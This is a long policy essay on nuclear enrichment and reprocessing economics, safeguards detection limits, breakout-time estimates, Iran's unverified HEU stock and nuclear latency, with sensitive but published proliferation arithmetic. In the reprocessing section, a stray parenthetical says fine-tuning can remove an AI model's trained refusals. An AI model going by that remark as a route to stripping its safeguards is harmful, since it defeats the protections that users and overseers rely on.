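In 1960 McCone also had the idea of saturating the market with cheap American reactor fuel so that other countries would see no point in enriching their own. Burr notes that McCone did not explain how this would deter a government that wanted weapons. The idea roughly describes what later happened with governments that only wanted electricity, although they had several suppliers instead of one. Urenco, Russia's Rosatom and France's Orano now account for most of the enrichment capacity that serves foreign customers, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS).

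Buying enrichment from them is cheap compared with building a plant. American utilities paid an average of about $107 per SWU in 2023, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). At that price, enrichment for the reactor in the example would cost about $11 million a year. Urenco's latest project in New Mexico is a multibillion-dollar investment, according to Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. It will add 2.1 million SWU a year, enough for about twenty such reactors. Even with more than fifty years in the business, Urenco, which began construction in August 2026, does not expect first production until 2032 or full capacity until 2036.

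Brazil is an example of a small national enrichment program. Its state company has produced enriched uranium since 2009, using centrifuges developed in Brazil. The first phase of its plant ran from 2000 to 2023 and aimed to meet 70 percent of one reactor's needs. The second phase is due to run until 2037 and would cover the country's other two reactors, one of which is still under construction.

The world also had too much enrichment capacity for much of the past fifteen years. Demand fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but operators kept their centrifuges spinning because stopping and restarting them is expensive. The spot price fell from a peak of $155 per SWU in 2011 to $34 in August 2018, according to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2021*. *More than We Need* (Macdonald, 2021) is a projection of world capacity written for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American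 group that opposes the spread of enrichment. Its introduction urged governments to declare that there was "no legitimate economic reason" for countries such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey to build plants.

That reading of the market was reasonable in 2021, but it is a weaker argument for staying out of enrichment than it looks, because enrichment makes up only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a national plant charged three times the market price, nuclear power would cost less than 10 percent more. They call this a small insurance premium for energy security, and a government may be willing to pay it even if it knows the plant will lose money.

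### Supply security and the reliance on Russia

A domestic enrichment plant would insure a government against a supplier that refuses to deliver. Wood and colleagues accept that the market had never failed by 2008, but they point out that no country had yet supplied nuclear fuel to an enemy. Iran had already learned that owning part of a foreign plant was an uncertain substitute for having one at home. Its share in Eurodif, the company behind the Tricastin diffusion plant, entitled it to some of the product but gave it no access to the technology, and it faced restrictions even on the product.

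More recently, Ukraine bought a share in the international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, which Russia set up in 2007 to give other countries a stake in enrichment without access to the technology. From 2012 the centre supplied Ukraine with 60,000 SWU a year. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The invasion also made Western utilities reconsider their dependence on Russia. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, according to RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that without Russia, American supply will have a gap of about 25 percent by 2028, which allied countries will have to help fill. The surplus that Macdonald described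 has been replaced by a rush for new capacity, and by August 2025 the spot price had reached $188 per SWU.

So far, the companies filling the gap are building in countries that already enrich. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists the main projects. Orano is adding 2.5 million SWU a year at Georges Besse II and plans a plant of 7.4 million SWU a year in Tennessee. Urenco is expanding in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. By the early 2030s, these projects will give countries on good terms with France, Britain or the United States more suppliers to choose from, which weakens the case for building their own plants. The case weakens much less for a country that thinks those governments might one day cut off its supply.

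RSIS argues that more countries are now considering enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks, and that newcomers have as good a claim to it as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and already enriches. It also objects to proposals to confine enrichment and reprocessing to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Such a limit would close the plants in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan and leave the rest of the world more dependent on Russia, which is one of the five and the largest enricher.

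## Plutonium reprocessing

A country with its own enrichment plant still needs a steady supply of uranium. Reprocessing once seemed to solve that problem, because the plutonium and leftover uranium in spent fuel could go back into reactors. In the early decades of nuclear power, the industry generally considered reprocessing essential.

### How reprocessing exposes the plutonium

Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the fission products that make spent fuel lethal to approach, leaving a compact powder that staff can handle in sealed glove boxes. (Fine-tuning can remove an AI model's trained refusals in a loosely similar way.)

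Civil plants use PUREX, the same basic process that weapons programmes used first. In *Time for Nuclear Recycling?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pochon (2026) notes that Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that uses it today. French and American developers have proposed variants that never isolate plutonium, and Japan's new plant at Rokkasho mixes the plutonium with uranium before turning the mixture into powder.

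Pochon thinks such mixtures would make theft less attractive. They would do less to stop the state that owns the plant. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman write in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that a mixture of plutonium and uranium has no radiation barrier, and that separating the two is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel.

### Breeder reactors and the expected uranium shortage

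Early planners thought uranium was very scarce and that ordinary reactors wasted most of it, since they mainly use the 0.7 percent that is uranium-235. Breeder reactors offered a solution because they turn uranium-238 into plutonium faster than they use up their own fuel. In principle, they could extract up to 100 times as much energy from the same uranium. A breeder programme depends on reprocessing, because the new plutonium must be separated before it can go into fresh fuel.

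The oil embargo of 1973 made the plan look urgent. The spot price of uranium rose from $8 to $40 a pound, according to Keeny's *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*. France invested heavily in reprocessing and hoped to build a fleet of breeders that would free it from imported energy. In the United States, a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, had reprocessed fuel from 1966 to 1972, and a much larger one, designed to process five tonnes of fuel a day, was under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina.

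### Ford's statement and Carter's deferral

President Gerald Ford broke with this plan on 28 October 1976, five days before a presidential election. He announced that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle". Reprocessing would go ahead only if there was good reason to think that the world could overcome the risk of proliferation, and avoiding proliferation "must take precedence over economic interests".

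Ford (1976) noted in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that separated plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. More than 30 countries had nuclear power plants or planned to build them, and French and West German companies had recently agreed to sell reprocessing plants abroad. The United States by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, so it could not control the technology alone. Ford asked all countries to avoid exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years. Suppliers would guarantee reactor fuel to customers who did without such plants. He also proposed international storage for civil plutonium and spent fuel, because he saw national control of plutonium as a primary risk.

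His opponent, Jimmy Carter, had promised in September to stop Barnwell until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only on a multinational basis, according to PBS. Carter won, and on 7 April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977), he refused Barnwell federal money and postponed commercial use of breeder reactors. He kept the American embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but promised more enrichment capacity and legislation to guarantee fuel deliveries abroad.

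Ford had been willing to give up reprocessing even at an economic cost. Carter argued that there would be little cost, because nuclear power could be "viable and economic" without it. A study group that Keeny had chaired for the Ford Foundation reached the same conclusion, and it briefed Carter soon after he took office. The group expected that higher uranium prices would lead companies to find more of it and mine poorer ores, as happens with other minerals. As long as uranium stayed cheap, making fresh fuel would cost less than separating plutonium from old fuel. The group found "no compelling reason" to introduce plutonium fuel before the end of the century.

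Carter launched an international review of the fuel cycle to persuade other countries to follow, but France, West Germany, Japan and Britain all refused to give up plutonium. Keeny admits that the United States had moved too quickly and was largely isolated. Clements (2024), an American campaigner against reprocessing, recounts that President Ronald Reagan reversed the deferral in 1981. By then private companies had little interest, and work on Barnwell and on the main American breeder project ended in 1983.

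Keeny is not a neutral judge of the decision, but uranium prices supported his group's forecast. By 1997 uranium cost about $12 a pound, less than a tenth of its inflation-adjusted price at the time of the study. Britain, Germany and the United States have since abandoned reprocessing, largely because of its cost and technical problems, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, an Associated Press report (Yamaguchi, 2026). Cheap uranium seems to have done more than the American example to limit reprocessing, so a lasting rise in the uranium price could lead more countries to reprocess.

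### The case for recycling

France and Japan import most of their energy, and both have treated plutonium as a domestic fuel. Pochon, who favours exploring recycling, calculates that with a full fleet of fast reactors, the type that includes breeders, France could meet its present energy needs for more than five centuries from its 320,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. Supporters also expect uranium to become scarcer. If the world triples its nuclear capacity by 2050, a goal more than twenty governments have pledged to work towards, the uranium deposits known today would run out by about 2070. Deposits that geologists think likely but have not yet found would extend the supply to about 2100.

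The other argument concerns waste. Pochon estimates that using plutonium in ordinary reactors, as MOX fuel, cuts the volume of waste for deep burial by a factor of about seven. If fast reactors also burned the longest-lived elements, the waste would remain highly toxic for about 1,000 years instead of up to a million. Japan has a more immediate need to move spent fuel, because its reactors' cooling pools are nearly 80 percent full and those at three plants will run out of room within five years.

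These benefits depend largely on fast reactors, which neither France nor Japan has brought into regular service. France's large prototype, Superphénix, joined the grid in 1986 and closed in 1997. Keeny calls it a dramatic failure, while Pochon blames its closure on a coalition deal with the Green Party. Japan's attempt at a reactor designed for plutonium also failed. Russia runs two large fast reactors. China connected its first to the grid in early 2024, according to Zhang (2026), and probably began trial operation of a second in autumn 2026. The first started on Russian HEU and the second probably did too, so the plutonium cycle that would justify them is still incomplete.

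Most countries that recycle plutonium lack fast reactors, so they use it only once, in MOX. France has about 2,500 tonnes of spent MOX and has not settled what to do with it, which makes the saving in waste look less impressive. The claim about toxicity is also weaker than it sounds because, as Pochon points out, the long-lived elements move very little through rock and so add little to the risk from a deep repository.

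### What recycling costs

Fuel makes up a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. At the June 2026 uranium price of $85 a pound, Pochon attributes about 85 percent of the cost to the reactor, 6 percent to uranium, 6 percent to enrichment and fuel fabrication, and 3 percent to storage and disposal. A reprocessing plant adds about 5 percent. Using MOX reduces the need for natural uranium by about a quarter, which saves only about 1.5 percent of the cost of electricity.

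If uranium cost three times as much, the saving would rise to 4.5 percent and nearly cover the cost of the plant. Pochon's full estimate, which includes more expensive fuel fabrication and cheaper disposal, also puts break-even at roughly triple the current uranium price. A complete system of fast reactors would cost 3 to 10 percent more than using fuel once, but it would break even at about double the current uranium price because it needs hardly any new uranium. That estimate assumes that a fast reactor costs only 20 percent more than an ordinary one, and little industrial experience supports that figure.

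A few percent on the price of electricity is not prohibitive, and is comparable to the premium that Wood and colleagues thought a government might pay for its own enrichment plant. Keeny says reprocessing persists in France, Japan and Russia because of institutional inertia and subsidy, but a country with few energy resources could reasonably choose to pay for more independence. The cost argument against reprocessing is therefore most persuasive to governments that trust the uranium market.

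### The risk from civil plants

Civil reprocessing could contribute to weapons if a terrorist group stole plutonium, or if a state secretly copied the technology in another plant or openly turned a civil plant over to military use. Pochon says that none of this has yet happened, and that countries set on getting weapons have mostly built their own fuel cycles, sometimes with foreign help. That record is weak evidence about what would happen if many more countries owned civil plants, because it covers only a handful of them, most in countries that already had nuclear weapons.

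Reprocessing and enrichment differ most in how easily they can be copied in secret. Pochon thinks reprocessing technology may be easier to copy than enrichment. But a secret plutonium programme needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and each is harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant. Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that can help reveal it. Pochon would confine commercial reprocessing, at least at first, to countries that already do it and are willing to sell the service to others.

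### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors check a reprocessing plant by taking the amount of plutonium there at the start of a period, adding what came in, subtracting what went out, and comparing the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, because some plutonium sticks to equipment or ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and every measurement has some error.

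In a large plant, a small percentage error in measurement amounts to a lot of plutonium. Johnson (2009), who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, uses that plant as an example in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*. The plant can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 1 percent plutonium, or about 8,000 kilograms. If the measurement uncertainty is 1 percent, the accounts cannot show whether 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, has been lost.

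A loss has to be much larger still before inspectors can be confident of detecting it. The expert guidelines behind the IAEA's goals allow a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If errors follow the usual bell curve and 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the alarm has to be set at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. To have a 95 percent chance of setting it off, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

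Detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × plutonium processed

= 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Losing one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would get more false alarms. Each false alarm disrupts the plant, and operators who see too many may start to ignore them.

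The formula also explains why small plants are easier to check and why more frequent accounting helps. The German pilot plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year.

| Plant and accounting period | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty at 1 percent | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, one year | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Plant the size of Rokkasho, one year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
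| Plant the size of Rokkasho, one week | 160 kg | 1.6 kg | 5 kg |

The weekly figure is optimistic because it leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant. It is also based on a 50-week year.

### Miller's argument and the later reviews

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this reasoning to argue that safeguards could not meet the IAEA's detection goals at large plutonium plants. *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* estimated that the smallest detectable loss at the planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kilograms. Miller thought it fair to judge safeguards by those goals, partly because strict standards would also help countries deter theft by their own staff. The agency had already adopted a looser target for large plants, based on what its instruments could achieve.

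Miller wrote that his conclusion might change if plants measured plutonium more precisely, both during processing and in the waste, and drew up their accounts every week. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reviewed the argument 15 years later and found little progress. The IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1 percent. Emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so for weekly accounts operators have to estimate the plutonium in the equipment while the plant runs. Kuperman and colleagues, with Lyman as a co-author, reached the same conclusion in 2014. One of the systems at Rokkasho for estimating the plutonium in running equipment had an uncertainty of 6 percent.

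Lyman is a long-standing critic of plutonium fuel, but the IAEA's own specialists also accept the basic limit. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that Rokkasho could not come close to the goal of detecting a loss of one significant quantity, even with an uncertainty of 0.7 or 0.8 percent. By the formula above, the smallest detectable loss at 0.7 percent would be about 184 kilograms.

Operating plants have had discrepancies on this scale. In 2003 Japan reported that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than it should have received, a difference of nearly 3 percent. A few months later Japan cut the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. At a nearby MOX plant, 69 kilograms had built up in the equipment by 1994, and the operator spent $100 million replacing and cleaning it. Nobody has shown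 that any of this plutonium was stolen or diverted, but the accounts could not rule that out within a month, as the detection goal requires.

### Cameras, seals and inspectors

Besides checking the accounts, inspectors use containment and surveillance, which means seals on tanks and cameras wherever material enters, leaves or could be diverted. Defenders of safeguards argue that these measures make up for the uncertainty in the accounts. If inspectors can show that no plutonium left the building by any route, a discrepancy of 80 kilograms is probably a measurement error. Johnson writes that the IAEA requires additional measures at Rokkasho for this reason, and that it could carry out many of them through random inspections at short notice.

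Experience at Karlsruhe gives this reply some support. Inspectors there copied readings from 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). The operator supplied the readings, but making false readings consistent across many recorders would have taken great effort.

Kuperman and colleagues accept that these methods help but deny that they can replace good accounts, since a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks to watch them all. They also cite a leak at Thorp, a British plant with some of the most advanced accounting in the world. In 2004 and 2005, a broken pipe there spilled solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff noticed first, because several safety instruments had failed. The leak shows that accounts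 supposedly kept in near real time can miss a loss of more than twenty significant quantities for most of a year, although it does not show that anyone could have taken the plutonium away, since it had collected inside the plant.

The case for cameras and seals is fairly convincing in Japan, where the operator helped design the system and the IAEA has never suspected an intention to divert. Rokkasho's safeguards team called "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in success. A supplier has to consider that a later government might stop cooperating, which would make inspections less reliable at the time they were most needed.

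### Rokkasho and the civil plutonium stocks

Construction of Rokkasho began in 1993. In 2014, the plant was due to open in 2016. In June 2026, Pochon still gave 2026 as the opening date but doubted that the plant would ever operate. By September, the project had no clear path forward, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), which reproduces a *Japan Times* article. At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 1,000 significant quantities of plutonium a year, though Japan already has far more plutonium than it has found a use for.

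Japan has the smallest of the four large civil plutonium stocks. The table gives the amounts at the start of 2025, as published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

| Owner | Civil plutonium | Significant quantities | Present policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 116.8 tonnes | 14,600 | Immobilise it and bury it |
| France | 99.5 tonnes | 12,400 | Use it in MOX |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | 8,300 | Use it in fast reactors |
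| Japan | 44.4 tonnes | 5,600 | Use it in MOX |

After decades of separating plutonium at Sellafield, Britain gave up the idea of using it as fuel in January 2025. China is building three reprocessing plants, but it stopped reporting its plutonium stock after 2016, so the current size is unknown. Worldwide, operators reprocess only about 15 percent of the spent fuel discharged each year, and 44 reactors, half of them in France, use MOX, a fuel that contains plutonium.

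### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States does not reprocess commercial spent fuel, but interest has revived. The Biden administration funded research into reprocessing, but Clements considers the financial and technical obstacles insurmountable. Some companies developing new reactors favour pyro-processing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements. Pochon thinks this would make the product harder to misuse, but nobody has tried the method on an industrial scale.

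Policy has changed more sharply for the plutonium left over from the American weapons programme. The government had planned to mix it with material that makes it hard to recover, then dispose of it. An executive order cancelled the disposal programme in May 2025, and in October the Department of Energy offered industry 19.7 tonnes, about 2,500 significant quantities, for use as reactor fuel. The department has since begun negotiating with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear.

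Using this plutonium does not require new reprocessing, because the government separated it long ago. Keeny made the same point in the 1990s about an earlier plan to turn surplus plutonium into MOX, and added that even free plutonium could not compete with ordinary uranium fuel without a subsidy. The new programme could still weaken the American case against reprocessing abroad. Carter told other countries that a nuclear industry could succeed without plutonium. That will be harder to argue if American companies come to depend on it.

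## Breakout time and nuclear latency

For uranium, analysts estimate a state's breakout time to one weapon's worth of material with a simple division:

Breakout time = separative work still needed / enrichment capacity

A state can shorten its breakout time by adding centrifuges, which raises its capacity, or by building up a stock of enriched uranium, which reduces the work still needed. The table gives the time two plants would need to make one significant quantity of HEU, 27.8 kilograms enriched to 90 percent, from four starting materials. The smaller plant is the size of Pakistan's at Kahuta, and the larger could fuel one big power reactor. As before, natural uranium leaves tails at 0.3 percent, and enriched uranium leaves tails at the natural level.

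| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still needed | At 5,000 SWU a year | At 105,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | 5,360 SWU | 13 months | 19 days |
| Uranium at 5 percent | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 3 months | 4 days |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 1 month | 36 hours |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 8 days | 10 hours |

By the time uranium reaches 60 percent, about 98 percent of the work is done. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) gives similar results for the first two rows, about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium and about 1,200 from uranium at 5 percent.

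### What the estimate leaves out

A state with a breakout time of eight days needs more than eight days to build a bomb, because the plant's product is a gas that the state still has to turn into metal parts. This step adds the IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks. The state needs more time if it has not already finished the rest of the device, and more still if it wants a warhead that fits on a missile.

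The division also assumes that the plant works at full efficiency from the first day and loses nothing. A plant built to make reactor fuel is poorly suited to making HEU. In the more realistic cases that Goldston and colleagues modelled, such a plant produced HEU at about half the ideal rate and got only about a sixth of the ideal amount from a given stock of reactor fuel. The operator would also need time to alter the plant.

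Breakout time also does not predict what a government will do. A state with enough material for one bomb but no finished bomb has given its enemies a reason to attack and has nothing to deter them with. A government might therefore prefer to wait until it could make several bombs, or never start. Breakout time is best treated as a rough lower limit on how long other governments would have to react.

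Even that holds only for an open breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants and tries to finish before anyone can stop it. A state could instead enrich uranium at an undeclared plant. Speed then matters much less, because other governments may not know there is anything to react to. A state could also combine the two by moving material from a declared store to a secret plant. The IAEA might notice the material was missing without knowing where it had gone, and the published breakout time would be of little use because it is based only on known centrifuges.

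### Iran and the one-year target

Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, Germany and the European Union. According to RSIS, the limits on enrichment were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at one year, to leave time for diplomacy in a crisis. The deal reduced Iran's enrichment capacity by cutting the number of working centrifuges. It also limited the size of the enriched stock and capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, so that more work would remain to make uranium for a weapon. By the figures in the table, a state that starts from natural uranium has a breakout time of one year if its capacity is about 5,400 SWU a year. If it already has some enriched uranium, its capacity must be lower to keep breakout time at one year.

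The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. Iran had installed more and better centrifuges by then, and it had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since 2021.

The estimates also became less reliable after February 2021, when Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and barred the IAEA from the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in declared plants, but they no longer knew how many Iran had made.

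IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock, for 13 June 2025, as 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's statements and the plants' past output. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that, by the IAEA's calculations, 440.9 kilograms is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further. The table gives about the same result, at 42 kilograms per significant quantity.

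Iran also had 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 percent. That could supply about ten more significant quantities, but each would take roughly ten times as much work as one from the 60 percent stock. Negotiators have therefore concentrated on the 60 percent stock, though it is much smaller.

### The strikes and the missing stock

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had just declared a fourth, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending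 cooperation with the agency.

An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void in November. Over the following months Iran let inspectors into nearly all the sites that had not been bombed, but none of the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and the inspections stopped.

Much of the highly enriched uranium had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA reported the day before the war that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the material was there, but nobody from the agency has been inside to check.

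Diplomacy has not restored access. In June, Grossi said inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites under an interim deal to end the war, but Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In September, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By late November, the only site the IAEA had inspected since the war began was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It had not verified the HEU for more than 17 months, although its goal is to detect any diversion of such material within one month.

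### Why a stock outlasts the plant

An enrichment plant is a fixed installation full of delicate machines, and its location is usually known. But the uranium it has produced is stored in cylinders that can be moved by truck and hidden in a tunnel. The uranium also stays usable, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

Enriched uranium also retains the separative work done to produce it. Producing 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent from natural uranium takes about 55,000 SWU by the formula for separative work, or eleven years' output from a plant of 5,000 SWU a year. Enriching all of it to weapon grade would take only about 1,200 SWU more. The strikes removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but unless they also destroyed the uranium or put it permanently out of reach, Iran still has the benefit of nearly all the work its plants had done. With that uranium, even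 a plant of 1,000 SWU a year, a fifth the size of the small one in the table, could produce a significant quantity in about six weeks.

Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium because of damage to its plants at Natanz and Fordow. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent likely survived the June 2025 strikes. The IAEA cannot confirm either point. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a useful breakout time, because the estimate of the stock dates from June 2025 and the remaining enrichment capacity is unknown.

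Separated plutonium also remains after the plants that produced it close, as it has in Britain. A government that wants to lengthen another state's breakout time therefore has to deal with the plant and also have the existing stock shipped abroad or diluted.

### Timely warning at a commercial plant

Iran's plants were small by commercial standards. Goldston and colleagues asked whether inspectors could raise the alarm in time at a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough for about 30 large reactors. Each month, such a plant makes about 45 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent. In an idealized calculation, it could turn one month's output into 80 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium in nine days.

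Their more realistic estimates are lower but still large:

| Plant and starting stock | Significant quantities of HEU |
|---|---|
| Whole plant of 4 million SWU a year, one month's stock at 5 percent | 13 in three days |
| One eighth of that plant making HEU while the rest supplies it | 12 a month, for as long as natural uranium arrives |
| Plant of 500,000 SWU a year, one month's stock at 5 percent | 1.7 in three days |

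These times exclude the work of altering the plant, but even with that work included, producing the first significant quantity might take only days. The IAEA's one-month detection goal is of little help here, because inspectors who met it exactly could find that the operator had already made a dozen significant quantities.

Goldston and colleagues thought instruments could give much faster warning. The IAEA had just begun using monitors that continuously measure the enrichment of gas in a plant's pipes, including in Iran under the 2015 deal. They proposed adding others, such as flow meters under IAEA seal, because weight measurements depend on equipment that the operator shares with the agency. To protect commercial secrets, each instrument would send only a short signal, perhaps every six hours, indicating that all was normal or that a person should check. If several instruments signaled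 a problem, inspectors could use their existing right to enter the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, and the director general could call the Board together within hours.

The alarm could probably come in time, at least at a plant with a cooperative operator. Several of the instruments were still in development in 2016, and all of them would need very low false alarm rates, since each false alarm could lead to an urgent inspection. Shipping enriched uranium out promptly would also help, because the amount of HEU the plant could make, and the time it would take, rise in proportion to the stock on site.

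Fast detection does not guarantee a fast response, however. If a government expels the inspectors, everyone knows at once that something is wrong, and the outcome depends on what other states can agree to do in the days that follow. Those states have known for well over a year that a large stock of Iran's HEU was out of the inspectors' sight, and they still have not got it back under inspection. For a supplier deciding whether to sell a large plant, the risk of a slow response is a stronger reason for caution than any weakness in the instruments.

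### How many states have had the ability

Nuclear latency is having the ability to make bomb material without making a bomb. Most researchers count a state as latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach listed 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. The version published as Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) gives each plant's country, process and dates, and records whether it had foreign help, served a military purpose or may have been built in secret.

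The list covers 31 countries that were latent at some point. By comparison, *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) counts 13 countries that have ever had nuclear weapons.

Far fewer states have significant plants today. SIPRI lists 14 states that enrich and ten that reprocess, and most of the ten are also among the 14, so about fifteen states have at least one kind of plant. Those without nuclear weapons are Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. The historical list is longer because it includes laboratory and pilot plants and states that later gave them up. By that definition, latent states range from one that once separated a little plutonium in a laboratory to Japan, which owns tonnes of it.

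### Whether latency deters, provokes or buys leverage

Latency could protect a state, since an attacker has to consider that its victim might respond by building a bomb. It could also invite an attack meant to prevent the state from building one. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), finds statistical and historical evidence that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but also that it triggers conflict and arms races.

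Latency has clearly failed to deter attacks on Iran since 2025. Iran was closer to weapon-grade material than any other state without the bomb, and it was attacked twice in nine months. One case does not prove that latency never deters, and attacks that latency prevented would be hard to find in the historical record. But Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium gave its enemies an urgent reason to strike, and a modest plant making reactor fuel under inspection would not have.

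Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) studies latency as a bargaining tool. A state can demand concessions in return for not going further, but the threat works only if others also believe the state will stop once they concede. A state with too little capability cannot make the threat credible, and one that has gone too far will struggle to convince others that it will stop. Iran's stock still has some bargaining value. According to Reuters (2026), it was a major sticking point in the talks to end the 2026 war, with President Donald Trump insisting that Iran give it up, and by June negotiators were working on a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later.

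Mattiacci and colleagues studied cooperation instead of conflict. They used event data, which record individual dealings between governments, to see how the United States treated latent states. Washington made more cooperative approaches to states with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants, and fewer to states that worked to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret. The researchers suggest that such approaches may help discourage states from building weapons.

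The result is a correlation, and friendship with the United States could explain part of it, since a friendly government has less reason to hide a laboratory and would receive more overtures anyway. If the effect is real, it creates a problem for suppliers, because a state might start a small enrichment programme partly to be offered something for limiting it.

### Is latency a form of proliferation?

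RSIS argues that the ability to enrich uranium is not in itself a cause for concern, because the NPT allows peaceful enrichment and states such as Brazil and Japan enrich under IAEA inspection with no intention of building weapons. It concludes that governments should worry more about a state's intentions than about its plants. To judge those intentions, it suggests that the IAEA supplement its technical data with intelligence and an understanding of regional politics, perhaps with help from outside groups such as NTI.

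This is right as a description of the law and of most latent states. Far more states have been able to make bomb material than have built bombs, and treating every enrichment plant as a step towards a weapon would misjudge most of them.

Intentions can change much faster than a plant wears out. Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force in May 1974, under a monarchy allied with the United States, and a revolution replaced that government less than five years later. A supplier who judged Iran's intentions in 1974 would have learned little about the government that would later own the plant. Intentions are also hard to establish. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and decades of intelligence work have not settled whether that is true. If the IAEA had to rule on motives, it would lose some of the authority it gets from reporting only what its inspectors can measure.

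RSIS expects the plants to matter more, because breakout times will fall as more states produce and store the richer fuel that some new small reactors will need. By the figures in the table, a stock at 20 percent needs only about a third as much further enrichment work as a stock at 5 percent. A state could build up the richer stock openly and for peaceful reasons, and a later government would inherit it and the shorter breakout time.

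## The London Club and the first trigger list, 1974 to 1978

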